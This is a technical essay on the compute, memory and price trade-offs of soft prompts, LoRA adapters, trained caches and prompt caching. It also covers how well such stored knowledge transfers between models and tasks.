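For a layer with a weight matrix W of 16.8 million entries, the forward pass multiplies W by the input x. If g is the gradient at the layer's output, the backward pass computes Wᵀg, the gradient for the input, and gxᵀ, the gradient for W. Each of these three products takes 16.8 million multiplications, and full fine-tuning needs all of them. Soft-prompt training freezes W and skips gxᵀ, but it still needs Wᵀg because the gradient has to pass through the layer to reach the prompt at the input. This saves about a third of the multiplications. LoRA also skips gxᵀ, but it needs a small number of extra multiplications for its own small matrices.

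Freezing the weights also saves only part of the memory used in training, because the software must still keep nearly as many of the model's internal vectors from the forward pass to compute gradients. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient and Memory-Efficient Tuning for Vision Transformer*, measured memory use on an image transformer. Full fine-tuning took 11.1 GB, training only a few prompt vectors took 8.1 GB, and training only a classifier on top, which needs no backward pass through the model, took 2.5 GB.

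The SoftPrompt paper acknowledges the same limit. In its measurements, training a soft prompt on four images at a time took about as much memory as training a rank-16 adapter on one. This suggests that the soft prompt needs less memory per image, though nowhere near thousands of times less. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding most of the internal vectors and recomputing them when needed, but it makes training slower.

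The training runs took a median of two hours on one A6000 GPU. Airport images took about 4 minutes, and high-resolution images of paper parts took up to 15 hours. The recommended procedure tests five nonzero prompt lengths for each new domain, so a typical domain needs about ten GPU-hours. That would cost about $35 at Together AI's H100 price of $3.49 an hour, and A6000s usually rent for less.

The frozen model needs no backward pass if the trained part never feeds back into it. In *Your representations are in the network*, Dukler, Achille and colleagues (2023) attached small attention modules to the internal vectors of image models and trained only the modules. On a model with 1.8 billion weights, this used 76% less GPU memory than full fine-tuning. They could also run the frozen model over the training images once, save its internal vectors and reuse them. With the vectors saved, 30 passes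 over about 8,000 car photographs took 30 seconds.

MLP Memory and ResMem also avoid backpropagating through the frozen model during training, because they only read its vectors and adjust its output. Memorilla has to backpropagate through all of Qwen3-8B at each training step, because its reader produces input vectors for the model.

### What freezing does save

Freezing saves a lot of optimiser memory. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every number it trains, in addition to the gradient. At 4 bytes each, that makes 12 bytes per trained number:

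| What is trained | Trained numbers | Gradient and optimiser memory |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of an 8B model | 8 billion | 96 GB |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 174.6 million | 2.1 GB |
| Soft prompt | 7,168 | 86 KB |

Full fine-tuning needs 96 GB of memory on top of the model itself, which is more than an H100's 80 GB. LoRA removes nearly all of that 96 GB, so the soft prompt's further saving of 2 GB hardly matters.

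The larger saving comes from sharing one model among many tasks. Suppose a company has 100 customers, each with its own adapted 8B model, and each customer asks only a few questions an hour. Fully fine-tuned copies take up 100 × 16 GB = 1.6 TB, which needs at least 20 H100s, or about $70 an hour at the price above, and the chips would be idle most of the time. With soft prompts, one chip can hold the frozen model and all 100 prompts, which take up about 3 MB in total. LoRA adapters also share the model, but 100 of them at rank 64 take up 67 GB unless the operator stores them at lower precision or keeps some off the chip.

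### Merged adapters and repeated prompts

A merged LoRA adapter adds no computation per query, because W₀ + BA has the same dimensions as W₀. If kept separate, the rank-64 adapter adds 174.6 million multiplications per token to the model's 8 billion, or about 2%.

The merged version is cheapest for one busy task, but it can't be shared across tasks. In the example with 100 customers, merging every adapter would again require the 20 chips.

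Each time a prompt is used, the model has to read its text, hold the resulting KV cache in memory and attend to it for every token of the answer. SoftPrompt's one to three vectors add negligible compute and memory. The automatically optimised text prompts that it beat run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, which the model processes again for every image. A trained cache does not have to be read, since its keys and values are already computed, but it still takes up memory, and the model still has to attend to it.

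Model providers have made repeated text much cheaper with prompt caching. The provider saves the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads the cache and charges less for those tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10.00 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $1.00 per million for tokens read from the cache, and $12.50 per million for tokens saved to it.

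The discount has grown with newer models, from 50% for GPT-4o to 75% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for GPT-5. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* gives 95% for GPT-6.1 Sol in late October.

Cached text expires, and storing it for longer costs more. According to Morph, 30 minutes of storage costs 1.25 times the input price and 12 hours costs 2.5 times. With a 90% discount on later reads, n requests that share text cached for 30 minutes cost 1.25 + 0.1(n − 1) times the price of reading it once, instead of n times. Caching therefore saves money from the second request with 30-minute storage and from the third with 12-hour storage. If questions about a document arrive once a day, caching doesn't help because the text expires between them.

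Retrieved passages rarely benefit from prompt caching, because they change with every question and the cache only reuses text that matches exactly. If the cache discount is 90%, reading 1,000 retrieved tokens costs as much as reading a fixed 10,000-token document from the cache. A hosted search can cost more than either. OpenAI charged $2.50 per thousand file searches, or $0.0025 each, while 100,000 cached tokens cost $0.002 at the short-context rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest recent model. If a document fits in the prompt and gets frequent questions, text retrieval may no longer be cheaper than including the whole document.

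### The break-even point

Fine-tuning costs money once and then saves some on every query. The number of queries needed to recover the cost is

queries to break even = building cost / saving per query

Suppose a company puts a 10,000-token staff handbook before every question and is considering training an adapter on the handbook instead. For its model Inkling 2 Small, the AI company Thinking Machines charges $0.30 per million tokens for input, $0.03 for cached input, $1.00 for output and $1.50 for training (*Models & Pricing*, 2026).

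The adapter needs training examples, so the model first writes 5,000 question-answer pairs averaging 400 tokens each. These 2 million output tokens cost $2.00, and reading the handbook from the cache 5,000 times costs another $1.50. Training companies generally charge for the length of the training data multiplied by the number of passes, plus any text used for checking (Together AI, *Pricing*). Five passes over 2 million tokens make 10 million training tokens, which cost $15.00, so building the adapter costs $18.50 in total.

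| How the model reads the handbook | Cost per query | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| In full every time | $0.003 | About 6,200 |
| From the cache | $0.0003 | About 62,000 |

Caching makes the break-even point ten times higher. The actual figure falls between the two rows and depends on how often the cached text expires between questions.

This calculation covers only one edition of the handbook. The company would have to pay the $18.50 again for each new edition, so with monthly revisions it would need about 2,000 questions a day to recover the cost against a cached prompt. If preparing and checking the training data takes a day of an engineer's time, at say $500, the break-even point rises to about 1.7 million questions. The calculation also assumes that the adapter answers as well as the model does with the handbook in its prompt, but in Deng's experiment an adapter invented answers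 to most questions about things its user had never mentioned.

Fine-tuning sometimes never recovers its cost, because the fine-tuned model costs more per token to run. OpenAI charged $2.00 per million input tokens and $8.00 per million output tokens for GPT-4.1, and $3.00 and $12.00 for fine-tuned versions of it. With a 500-token question and a 300-token answer, the higher rates add $0.0017 to each query. Cached prompt tokens cost $0.50 per million, so fine-tuning lowers the cost per query only if it removes more than 3,400 of them. Removing the 10,000-token handbook saves $0.0033 per query, so it would take about 76,000 queries to recover the $250 that OpenAI charges for training on the same 10 million tokens.

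Few companies can now choose this option, because OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down. Fine-tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

Hosted prices also include the provider's profit. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that for small models, Thinking Machines' training service costs two to four times as much as renting the chips directly. The article is on the site of a company that rents out computing power, so the estimate may favour renting.

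The break-even point for a trained cache can be calculated in chip time instead of prices. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed half an hour on eight H100s, or 14,400 chip-seconds, to train one good cache. At the peak speeds they measured, a 300-token answer takes about 0.03 chip-seconds with a short cache (10,000 tokens per second) and 2.3 with the full text of a long document (130 tokens per second). The trained cache therefore saves about 2.28 chip-seconds per answer and breaks even after about 6,300 questions.

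A break-even point of 6,300 questions is high for one patient's record. An annual report might get that many from analysts, but if they all ask about the same report, the server can share one copy of the full cache among them, and much of the memory saving disappears. Some saving remains, because a server using the full cache must still attend to all of it for every token. The 6,300 figure assumes that every user has a different document, and in that case each document gets few questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe their training code as unoptimised and suggest running it at night on idle chips. Optimising the code or using idle chips would lower the break-even point.

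### In-context examples in 2022 and now

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) is the best-known argument that small-scale training beats prompting, though it predates all of these prices. It compared training on a handful of examples with putting them in the prompt. Its method, T-Few, trains a few vectors that rescale some of the internal vectors of T0, a model with 11 billion weights. After training on a median of 41 examples per task, T-Few scored 72.4% on a set of classification tasks, while GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and the examples in its prompt, scored 66.6%.

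The paper counts arithmetic operations. A model like GPT-3 with N weights needs about 2N operations to read a token and 6N to train on one. T0 has a different design that needs about half as many. The paper compares the two like this:

| | T-Few | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations | None |
| One query | 1.1 × 10¹² operations | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations |
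| Storage per task | 4.2 MB | 16 KB |

Training T-Few took about as many operations as answering 20 questions with GPT-3. It took half an hour on one chip and cost about $2.

This count leaves out the vectors' initial training on a mixture of other tasks. That training took 100,000 steps of 16 examples, compared with 1,000 steps of 8 examples for each new task. It used 200 times as many examples as adapting to one task, but it happens only once and raised accuracy by only a point or two.

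The paper also considers caching but dismisses it. Storing the keys and values of the 41 examples would cut GPT-3's computation by a factor of about 41, but GPT-3 would still need far more than T-Few. The remaining gap is about 32-fold and comes entirely from the choice of model, since GPT-3 has 16 times as many weights as T0 and needs twice as many operations per weight. By this count, T-Few would have no per-query advantage over cached prompting if both used the same model. With GPT-3's examples cached, T-Few makes up for its training computation after about 780 queries instead of 20.

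Providers now offer caching as a standard product. The 2022 comparison that favoured training assumed that the model processes every example again for every question, so it now applies mainly to infrequent queries. The 2N estimate leaves out the work of attending to cached tokens, which is one reason providers still charge 5–10% of the full price for them.

The accuracy result is stronger than the cost argument. A smaller model trained for one task can still outperform a larger general one, and its size makes each query cheaper. A company that switches to such a model saves money mostly because the model is smaller, and it could combine that model with any kind of memory.

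### Labels, synthetic questions and plain text

Ten labelled images is a very small training set, but someone who knows the field has to draw and label the boxes. An hour of a radiologist's time probably costs more than the ten GPU-hours of training. The SoftPrompt paper suggests that ten images are enough to show a model what to look for but too few to set millions of weights. It doesn't test whether LoRA pulls ahead with hundreds of images. A project also needs labelled images to check the result, and the Gemma-4-12B tests suggest that ten can be too few for that.

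Synthetic questions, as in Cartridges and MeMo, use computing instead of an expert's time, and they can train a LoRA adapter, a cache or a memory model. This works when the knowledge is written down and the model can already understand it. It doesn't work for the medical images in SoftPrompt's benchmark. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about zero on dental X-rays, so its labels for more X-rays would be nearly useless as training data.

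Unlabelled documents, which most companies already have, are enough for text retrieval and for a nearest-neighbour datastore. They help only if they contain the answer. For example, a model won't learn to find cracks in photographs of castings from maintenance reports.

The available data depends mostly on the kind of knowledge, and fine-tuning can use labelled images and synthetic questions just as a memory can. The methods differ in how much data they need. In Ashok and colleagues' tests, retrieval needed fewer recorded moves than fine-tuning. Retrieval can also search books and film scripts as they are, without the 1.3 million generated questions that MeMo needed.

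## Where stored knowledge fails to transfer

People who have built a memory for one model and one task often want to reuse it with a newer model, on a related task, or for questions that need several stored items at once.

### Two models, two coordinate systems

A soft prompt works because the frozen model responds to particular directions in its embedding space. Another model may use different directions for the same things. For example, two tiny models could each have embeddings of two numbers, with model B's space being model A's turned by 90 degrees.

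| Meaning | Vector in model A | Vector in model B |
|---|---|---|
| "add" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "translate" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Models A and B work equally well, because rotating every vector by the same angle preserves all lengths and dot products. But training a soft prompt for translation on A gives (0, 1), and the same vector makes B do addition. Representation coupling means that a trained memory works only with the model whose internal vectors shaped it.

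In this example, turning the prompt by 90 degrees as well fixes the problem and gives (−1, 0). Real models differ by more than a rotation, but a rotation still works surprisingly well. In *Plato’s Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one model the text "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its internal vector at "Germany" with another model's vector for "France", rotated and multiplied by a single scale factor. A successful swap changes the answer from Berlin to Paris. Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they used the model's own vector for "France". More flexible maps rarely did better.

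That vector came from a model reading ordinary text, but gradient descent can push a soft prompt into parts of the space where no ordinary word lies. A map fitted to ordinary text may be inaccurate there. Moving SoftPrompt's vectors unchanged from one Qwen model to a newer one gave only weak evidence of transfer.

### Moving a soft prompt

*Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (Wu, Wu and Mou, 2023) describes a soft prompt by its similarity to words that both models know. In a toy example, the prompt (0.6, 0.8) in model A has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "add" and 0.8 with "translate". The vector with the same similarities in model B is (−0.8, 0.6), and a search can find it without training on the task. However, *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the second model did worse with the transferred prompt than the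 first did with the original, which leaves little reason to transfer it.

Their own method is for a customer who wants to adapt a company's large model without sending the company any private data:

1. The company trains a small model to imitate the large one and gives it to the customer.
2. The customer trains a soft prompt on the small model, using the private data.
3. The company trains a soft prompt for the large model on a small public dataset. The loss rewards it for matching the predictions of the prompted small model, and for shifting the large model's predictions in the way the first prompt shifted the small model's.

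Wang and colleagues report that the large model improves with the transferred prompt. But the company trains a new prompt using the old one as a guide, so the stored vectors aren't transferred. The small model was also built to imitate the large one, and transfer between two unrelated models would probably be harder.

Another approach is to turn the vectors into text, which any language model can read. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained soft prompts for hundreds of tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and paired each with a written description of its task. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model to write the description from the vectors. On new tasks, the translated text scored 0.22 for word overlap with the correct answers, about 32% of the soft prompt's score, compared with 13% for the best earlier method. The translations scored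 no lower on GPT-4o-mini.

Some translations were badly wrong. For a soft prompt that rated film reviews on a five-step scale, the translator wrote an instruction to sort sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO". But even the original task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so poor translation isn't the main reason for the loss. A short instruction evidently can't replace vectors trained on 450 examples. The translator also learned only to name the task, because its training texts didn't explain how to solve it.

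Kongsomjit and colleagues tested the translator only on soft prompts from Llama-3.1-8B. They assume it would fail on prompts from another model, and that each model would need its own translator.

### Moving caches and lookup tables

KV caches transfer fairly well between closely related models. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) fits a linear map for each attention head, without gradient descent, between models in the same family whose heads match in number and size. For the best pairs, the receiving model kept 73–98% of the accuracy it has when it processes the text itself.

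In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) passed the memory of a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights to a sibling with 9 billion. These models keep a KV cache in some layers and a recurrent memory, a set of fixed-size matrices updated at every token, in the others. The small model read 4,096 tokens, and the large one continued from the converted memory without seeing them. In predicting the next 64 tokens, the large model got 91.8% of the benefit of reading the text itself, and it did better than the small model. Copying the recurrent matrices unchanged worked better than Villani's learned maps, so the siblings seem to share part of their coordinate system. Villani tested only one pair of models in one direction, and didn't test free writing.

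In *Cross-Model Memory Transfer via Target-Side Reader Adaptation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) moved a memory between unrelated model families. The memory is an Engram, a large table of trained vectors, each indexed by a short sequence of words. A fixed rule computes each vector's address from its words, so lookup requires no learning. A small trained network, the reader, then converts the retrieved entry into vectors the model can use and adds them at chosen layers. Villani discusses the paper, and Sina's Chinese news article *借来的记忆* ("Borrowed Memory", 2026) describes its experiments.

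Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers computed the addresses from the plain text instead. They froze the table that they had trained with one model, froze a second model, and trained only a new reader. Perplexity fell in all nine pairings of three models, by 1.6% to 15.7%. The clearest test moved a table from Llama 2 to Mistral-7B:

| What Mistral-7B had | Average accuracy on question answering, % |
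|---|---|
| Nothing added | 32.1 |
| Llama's table, read by Llama's reader unchanged | 33.5 |
| No table, but a feed-forward network as large as the new reader | 34.5 |
| Llama's table with its addresses shuffled, and the new reader | 32.5 |
| Llama's table and the new reader | 38.5 |

The shuffled table shows that the stored contents matter, and the second row shows that the old reader hardly works on the new model. The reader's design matters too. A reader that fed the table into one layer scored 34.2, and one that fed it into two scored 37.5. OLAResearch's *XMemTransfer model bundle* contains both the Llama table and the Mistral reader for others to test.

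Scores on science questions rose by up to 3.7 points, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model rejects common misconceptions, fell slightly at all four model sizes. Sina suggests that extra associations make a model more likely to favour a plausible falsehood.

Memories that correct a model's output need only a shared vocabulary to transfer between models, so MemSFT's biology memory could be used with four Qwen3 models unchanged. Wei and colleagues adapted Qwen3 memories for biology, law and finance to OLMo models, which have a different vocabulary, using 20% of the usual training. On average, the adapted memories did better than full domain training, but they did worse on biology.

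### New classes and new tasks

A memory can fail on the model it was trained with if the task changes. The best-studied case involves CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that compares images with text. To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a tulip" for each class and picks the phrase closest to the image. CoOp (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trained vectors that all classes share. In a follow-up paper the same year, the group trained these vectors on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested them on the other half.

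| Average accuracy, % | Classes seen in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a written phrase | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 |
| PromptSRC | 84.3 | 76.1 |

CoOp's accuracy rose 13 points on the classes it was trained on but fell 11 points on new ones. The training loss penalises only mistakes among the known classes, so the prompt can learn any cue that separates them. For example, a prompt that emphasises colour may separate tulips from violets but fail on two new flowers that are both yellow.

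CoCoOp, from the follow-up paper, adds a small network that adjusts the vectors to each image. This recovered most of the loss, but the score was still below plain CLIP's. PromptSRC (Khattak, Wasim and colleagues, 2023) adds a training penalty when the prompts move the model's outputs away from those of frozen CLIP, and it beat the written phrase on both halves. Data mixing for trained caches works on the same principle.

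A prompt from one task can still be a useful starting point for another. In *SPoT* (2022), Vu, Lester and colleagues trained a soft prompt on one or more source tasks, then continued training it on the target task. This matched or beat fine-tuning for every size of T5, with up to 27,000 times fewer trained parameters per task. They also tested 160 combinations of 26 language tasks and found that many tasks help each other. But the target task still needs its own training data. Loading an old prompt unchanged, as the T0 prompt library did, raised scores by only about two points.

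Similarity between tasks also matters for other trained memories. *ElasticMem* (2026) tested MemGen, an earlier system that learns to write its memories as internal vectors. On LoCoMo's questions about long conversations, MemGen scored 68.2% after training on that kind of task, 63.7% after training on another conversational benchmark, and 54.8% after training on ALFWorld's household tasks. Soft prompts did transfer between the AMC and AIME contests, but those contests are much more alike than household tasks and questions about conversations.

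Text memories have the same weakness. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) tested stored guidance on when to decline a question. Guidance learned with one model often helped another, but it transferred much less reliably to another dataset. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) found that lessons from other benchmarks helped a model with image problems that need spatial reasoning but conflicted with the requirements of some other tasks.

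### Questions that need two stored facts

Suppose a memory holds the facts that Anna Berg founded Nordlys and that she was born in Tromsø. Neither fact alone answers the question of where the founder of Nordlys was born.

If software puts both sentences in the prompt, the model can read the name in one and look for it in the other. The hard part is finding the second sentence, which doesn't mention Nordlys. A model that searches again after learning the founder's name avoids much of this difficulty. In the MeMo tests on MuSiQue, the model did much better when given exactly the right documents than with the best retrieval system, but it still missed more than a quarter of the questions, so search isn't the only problem.

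Facts in the weights cause a different problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. The models failed when they had to answer without writing out the steps. They could succeed if they already knew one of the two facts from pretraining. A likely reason is that a transformer works through its layers in order. It has to identify "Anna Berg" early enough for a later layer to supply the birthplace, and training on separate facts doesn't ensure that the second fact is available in those later layers.

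In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models generally handled reversed questions and simple deductions better when the same information was in the prompt than when it was in the weights. Fine-tuned models did better when the researchers first had a model write out inferences from the facts and added them to the training data. MeMo's merged questions serve the same purpose. But someone has to anticipate which facts will need to be combined, and 1,000 facts make 499,500 pairs.

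Separately trained memories also interfere with each other, as the collapse with twenty patient caches showed. The moved Engram table made correct answers more probable on HotpotQA's two-document questions, but a table of short phrases can't itself combine information from the two documents.

### What travels best

Text can be given to an unrelated model without conversion, though heavy compression can make it transfer poorly. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas, which included a worked example. For each of six models, they used software to delete pieces of the prompt as long as the model's output stayed the same, which removed 65% of the characters on average. They then gave each shortened prompt to the other five models.

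When the models always chose the most probable token (temperature 0), 22 of the 30 transfers gave usable output, with an average accuracy of 78% among those 22. The prompt shortened for Gemma-2-9B worked on all five other models, with 96.7% accuracy, while the one for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. Repeating the procedure with some randomness in the output (temperature 0.5) produced a shortened prompt for Qwen of about 97 tokens instead of 63, which worked on all five with 93.4% accuracy. Longer prompts generally transferred better, but length doesn't fully explain the results, because a 29-token prompt from Llama-3.3-70B still scored about 49% on other models. The study used one task and two test inputs, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

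Another model can also use the notes a model writes about past conversations, but their quality depends on which model wrote them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each store 48 invented histories, then answer questions from both models' stores. The histories were stored in two formats, free-form notes and records with fixed fields such as project, deadline and date.

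| Store, and the model that wrote it | Llama answers, % correct | Qwen answers, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Notes by Llama | 37.6 | 33.9 |
| Notes by Qwen | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Records by Llama | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| Records by Qwen | 84.5 | 98.8 |

If Qwen replaces Llama and keeps using Llama's notes, it scores 13 points lower than with its own notes, while Llama scores 10 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. Each model can read the other's notes, but Llama's leave out more. In a preliminary test, Llama kept 64.5% of the necessary evidence and Qwen kept 85.6%. The choice of writer matters less when the models writing the notes are stronger. In *ContextFact* (2026), changing the model that wrote a text memory moved accuracy by at most 1.9 points, while changing the model that read it moved accuracy by 6.8 to 8.1 points.

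The records were nearly the same whichever writer produced them, but Goyal and Ray had designed the fields to fit the events in the histories they used. In ordinary use, a record omits any information that has no matching field.

The search index over a text store can suffer from representation coupling even when the text doesn't. Goyal and Ray replaced an embedding model with its next version, which also produces vectors of 1,024 numbers. Re-embedding every passage raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%. Re-embedding half of them raised it to only 47.5%, and the software gave no error. Half the work gave slightly less than half the gain, so mixing these two closely related versions did little extra harm, but mixing unrelated models could do much more.

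Re-embedding cost about 1.3 cents per history and always worked because the original text was still available. Notes were harder to repair. Rewriting them without the original conversation never brought them to 90% of the score of fresh notes. With the conversation, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did because it ran out of room for its output. The original text takes the most space and the most reading, but a new model can build any of the other stores from it.
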